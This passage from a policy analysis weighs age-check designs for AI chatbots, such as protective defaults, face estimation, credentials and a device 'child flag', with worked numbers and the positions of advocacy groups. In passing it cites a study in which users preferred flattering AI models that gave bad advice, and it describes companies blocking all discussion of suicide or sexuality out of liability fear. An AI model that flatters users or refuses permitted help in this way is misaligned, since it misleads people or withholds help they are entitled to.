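| 80% | 800,000 | 4,000 | 144,000 | 180,000 |

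Protective defaults collects fewer face images than inference first only if fewer than 18% of users ask, and it rejects fewer adults only if fewer than 10% do. It lets in fewer minors whatever share of users ask, since the face check would accept only 5,000 even if everyone did. The minors who ask may be older than average. If they were all 16 or 17, the scanner that accepts 11% of that age group would raise the number of minors admitted in the first row from 1,000 to 2,200.

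Defaults plus credentials comes closest to meeting both demands, provided that the restricted version is good enough for most adults to stay on it.

### What would adults have to give up?

The protective-defaults design applies to chatbots an approach EPIC proposed for social media under the SAFE for Kids Act. EPIC's proposal would require a service that insisted on asking about age at sign-up to let people skip the question, and to treat anyone who skipped it as a minor. Because everyone could use the rest of the platform without proving their age, EPIC expects the design to weaken the constitutional objections to the law. Lueks and colleagues describe a British precedent, a data protection code that lets services children are likely to use either treat all users as children or reliably distinguish children from adults. California's SB 1119 gives chatbot companies a similar choice.

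EPIC designed its proposal for feeds and nighttime notifications, which a social network can switch off while leaving the posts in place. Adults may still miss these features. According to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a report by a technology policy think tank, Meta offered users a chronological feed in 2023, and many preferred the personalized one. A chatbot's restrictions can affect any reply, so how much adults lose varies greatly from one protection to the next.

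| Protection | What adults lose | Could it apply to everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Referral to a crisis service | Almost nothing | Yes |
| No claims to be human or to have feelings | Little, except for people who want a companion | Yes, as a default |
| No flattery | A tone that many users like | Probably |
| No use of personal matters from earlier sessions | Help that builds on their health, family or work troubles | Only at a high price |
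| No erotic conversation | A lawful product for those who want it | Yes, as a default |
| Alerts to a parent | Not applicable | No, because it needs a linked parent |

Whether to restrict flattery is a harder question than it looks. ITIF opposes such rules, arguing that the term is too vague and citing a study in *Science* in which users preferred flattering AI models even when the models gave bad advice. Despite that preference, the bad advice is a reason to make a plainer tone the default for adults too. Adults who wanted more warmth could choose it in the settings, except where a law like New York's ties that choice to an age check.

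Memory is the hardest case. New York restricts the use of *personal* matters, so without checking the user's age, an assistant could presumably remember a programming project from last week but not that the user has diabetes. People who use a chatbot to manage an illness get most of its value from remembering such details, so they would ask for the adult version. In the example, each additional 10% of users who ask adds 100,000 face images, 18,000 rejected adults and 500 minors with adult accounts. Legislators' choice of which features to ban therefore affects how many faces companies scan.

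Companies also influence the share of users who ask for adult features. An operator that earns more from those features could offer them in a pop-up at the start of every chat, and a design that depends on few people asking would then collect face data from nearly as many people as one that checks everybody. A rule could confine the offer to the settings menu. EPIC also wants social media companies to give people who decline the check a proper alternative feed, and a similar duty for chatbots would stop operators from deliberately making the restricted version poor.

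#### Where the service still needs to know

Crisis support mostly works without an age check. ITIF reports that California's SB 243 requires a protocol for any user who expresses suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service, and that eight other states, including New York, take similar approaches. A company that misjudges a 15-year-old's age must still refer her to a crisis service. Age matters for later steps, such as alerting a parent or reporting suspected child abuse. For these, the service can usually act on the age the user gives, since an adult in crisis has little reason to claim to be 15. ITIF cautions that parents don't always have their child's best interests in mind, so an automatic alert could put some teenagers in danger.

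A company worried about liability could apply protective defaults badly by stopping the restricted version from discussing suicide, eating disorders or sexuality at all. In the example, 720,000 adults would lose that help along with the minors. ITIF expects this result from vague duties to prevent harm.

Erotic conversation requires a more reliable age check than chatbot memory does. Where criminal law forbids supplying content to minors, as it often does with pornography, Lueks and colleagues consider credentials the minimum, because parental controls give the service no assurance that anyone has checked. A chatbot could therefore use a face check for memory and a credential for erotica. In New York, it could make the erotica check stricter than the law requires but could not relax the memory check.

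A single restricted version also treats a nine-year-old like a 17-year-old. Younger children have more trouble telling the real from the imaginary, as ITIF points out, so a reminder that the chatbot isn't a person may mean little to them. Even with protective defaults for everyone, a company is still responsible for noticing when a child says she is in second grade.

### Should chatbots check ages at all?

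TechRadar's *The price to pay* (2026) reports that more than 400 scientists signed a letter in March 2026 calling for a moratorium on age checks until solid evidence shows that they are feasible and what effects they have. The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA, 2026) replied to ten of the letter's claims. As AVPA summarizes them, the scientists argue that age checks would make people prove their age for routine activities that need no proof offline, that users can easily get around the checks, and that there is no scientific consensus that restricting access improves young people's wellbeing.

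How persuasive the letter is depends largely on the design. If only people who ask for adult features must prove their age, and 80% of users never ask, most people never prove anything. The worry about infrastructure remains, because Lueks and colleagues observe that governments could later extend the system to other content or use it to shut out other groups. AVPA cites evidence from the UK and Australia as a reason not to wait, but that evidence has so far shown modest effects at best.

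AVPA's best argument is that the scientists judge age checks by the worst systems, those with central databases of identity documents, when double-blind tokens and a choice of methods avoid most of those dangers. It also compares age checks to legal drinking ages, which society keeps even though some bars ignore them. It concedes that the scientists' letter identifies real implementation risks and that no safeguard achieves perfect compliance. In a separate letter, described in Biometric Update's *AVPA, academics, advocacy groups trade letters over age assurance tech*, the industry asked for independent testing and explicit rules on data minimization.

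Two of AVPA's points fit chatbots poorly. It calls keeping adults out of children's spaces the more important use of age checks, but a user alone with a chatbot is not sharing a space with children. It also recommends regular re-verification to discourage credential sharing, but rechecking the 145,000 approved accounts in the protective-defaults example every month would require 1.6 million face images over the following 11 months. An anonymous credential could be rechecked without any images, though an adult willing to lend a phone once might well do so again.

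ITIF also opposes checking every chatbot user's age. It would instead have Congress require operating systems to offer a "child flag" that parents could switch on when setting up a device and that apps and websites would have to respect. The chatbot would collect no new data. ITIF argues that parents know their children better than legislators do, and that nobody can clearly define a "violent conversation", for example, when a student asks about a war. It concedes that recent suicides show a need for regulation and that face estimation is more private than an ID check.

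The child flag reverses protective defaults by giving everyone the adult version unless a parent sets the flag. In the example, it would require no images and reject no adults. Parents would have to flag 85.5% of minors to let in as few as the inference-first design does, and 99% to match protective defaults. Neither seems likely for older teenagers. Lueks and colleagues nevertheless rank parental controls first, followed by checks on the device and then credentials, while conceding that parental controls work only where parents are engaged and capable. They reason that minors can get around both intrusive and unintrusive systems, so the less intrusive one is the better choice. That holds for VPNs, which a teenager has to find, but a teenager whose parent never sets the flag has nothing to get around.

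Who should be responsible for errors is also disputed. A device-based flag shifts part of the work to Apple, Google and Microsoft. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance* (2026) accepts a narrow duty for operating systems to pass on an age signal to support safer defaults, but would keep the main legal responsibility with the app's developer, however it learns the user's age. That seems right for chatbots, since only the company running the chatbot controls what it says to a 14-year-old.

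The institute's broader position combines limits on both errors with a choice of methods. It suits any of the four designs, and a single test could show how inference first and protective defaults differ. Winecoff and Cooper concede that age checks aren't a safety measure by themselves, that offering more methods gives minors more ways to get past the checks, and that regulators shouldn't aim to stop every minor. They would also let a company keep evidence long enough for a short appeal, which New York's chatbot law appears to forbid. An operator there can avoid much of the conflict by rejecting fewer adults.

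EPIC's position is closer to the industry's than its reputation as a privacy group suggests. It has filed two court briefs supporting the age assurance requirement in a California social media law, and it would let operators infer that a user is an adult from data they already hold, once the attorney general has approved the method. Google could infer this about anyone who opened an account 18 years ago, though no chatbot account is that old yet. In return, EPIC wants strict deletion of data. Its *FTC should develop privacy protective age assurance standards, leading orgs say* describes a letter in which EPIC and other groups objected that the FTC's policy statement weakens the rules on keeping and deleting children's data.

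Child-safety groups also support privacy protections. When Common Sense Media (2026) welcomed New York's final social media rules, it praised the duty to minimize the collection and retention of personal data. The groups' strongest argument is that a companion chatbot may harm a child far more than a minute spent taking a selfie harms an adult. That argument favors protective defaults over inference first, because it gives more weight to keeping out 13,500 more minors than to sparing 18,000 more adults an ID check.

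Age assurance doesn't necessarily mean banning minors altogether. *Age Assurance as a spectrum* (2026), from the British children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, calls age assurance a "gateway" to a better digital world for children but regards blanket bans as a blunt use of it, because they relieve companies of the duty to design age-appropriate products. A chatbot company that locks out every minor it detects would have little reason to make its product safe for those it misses.
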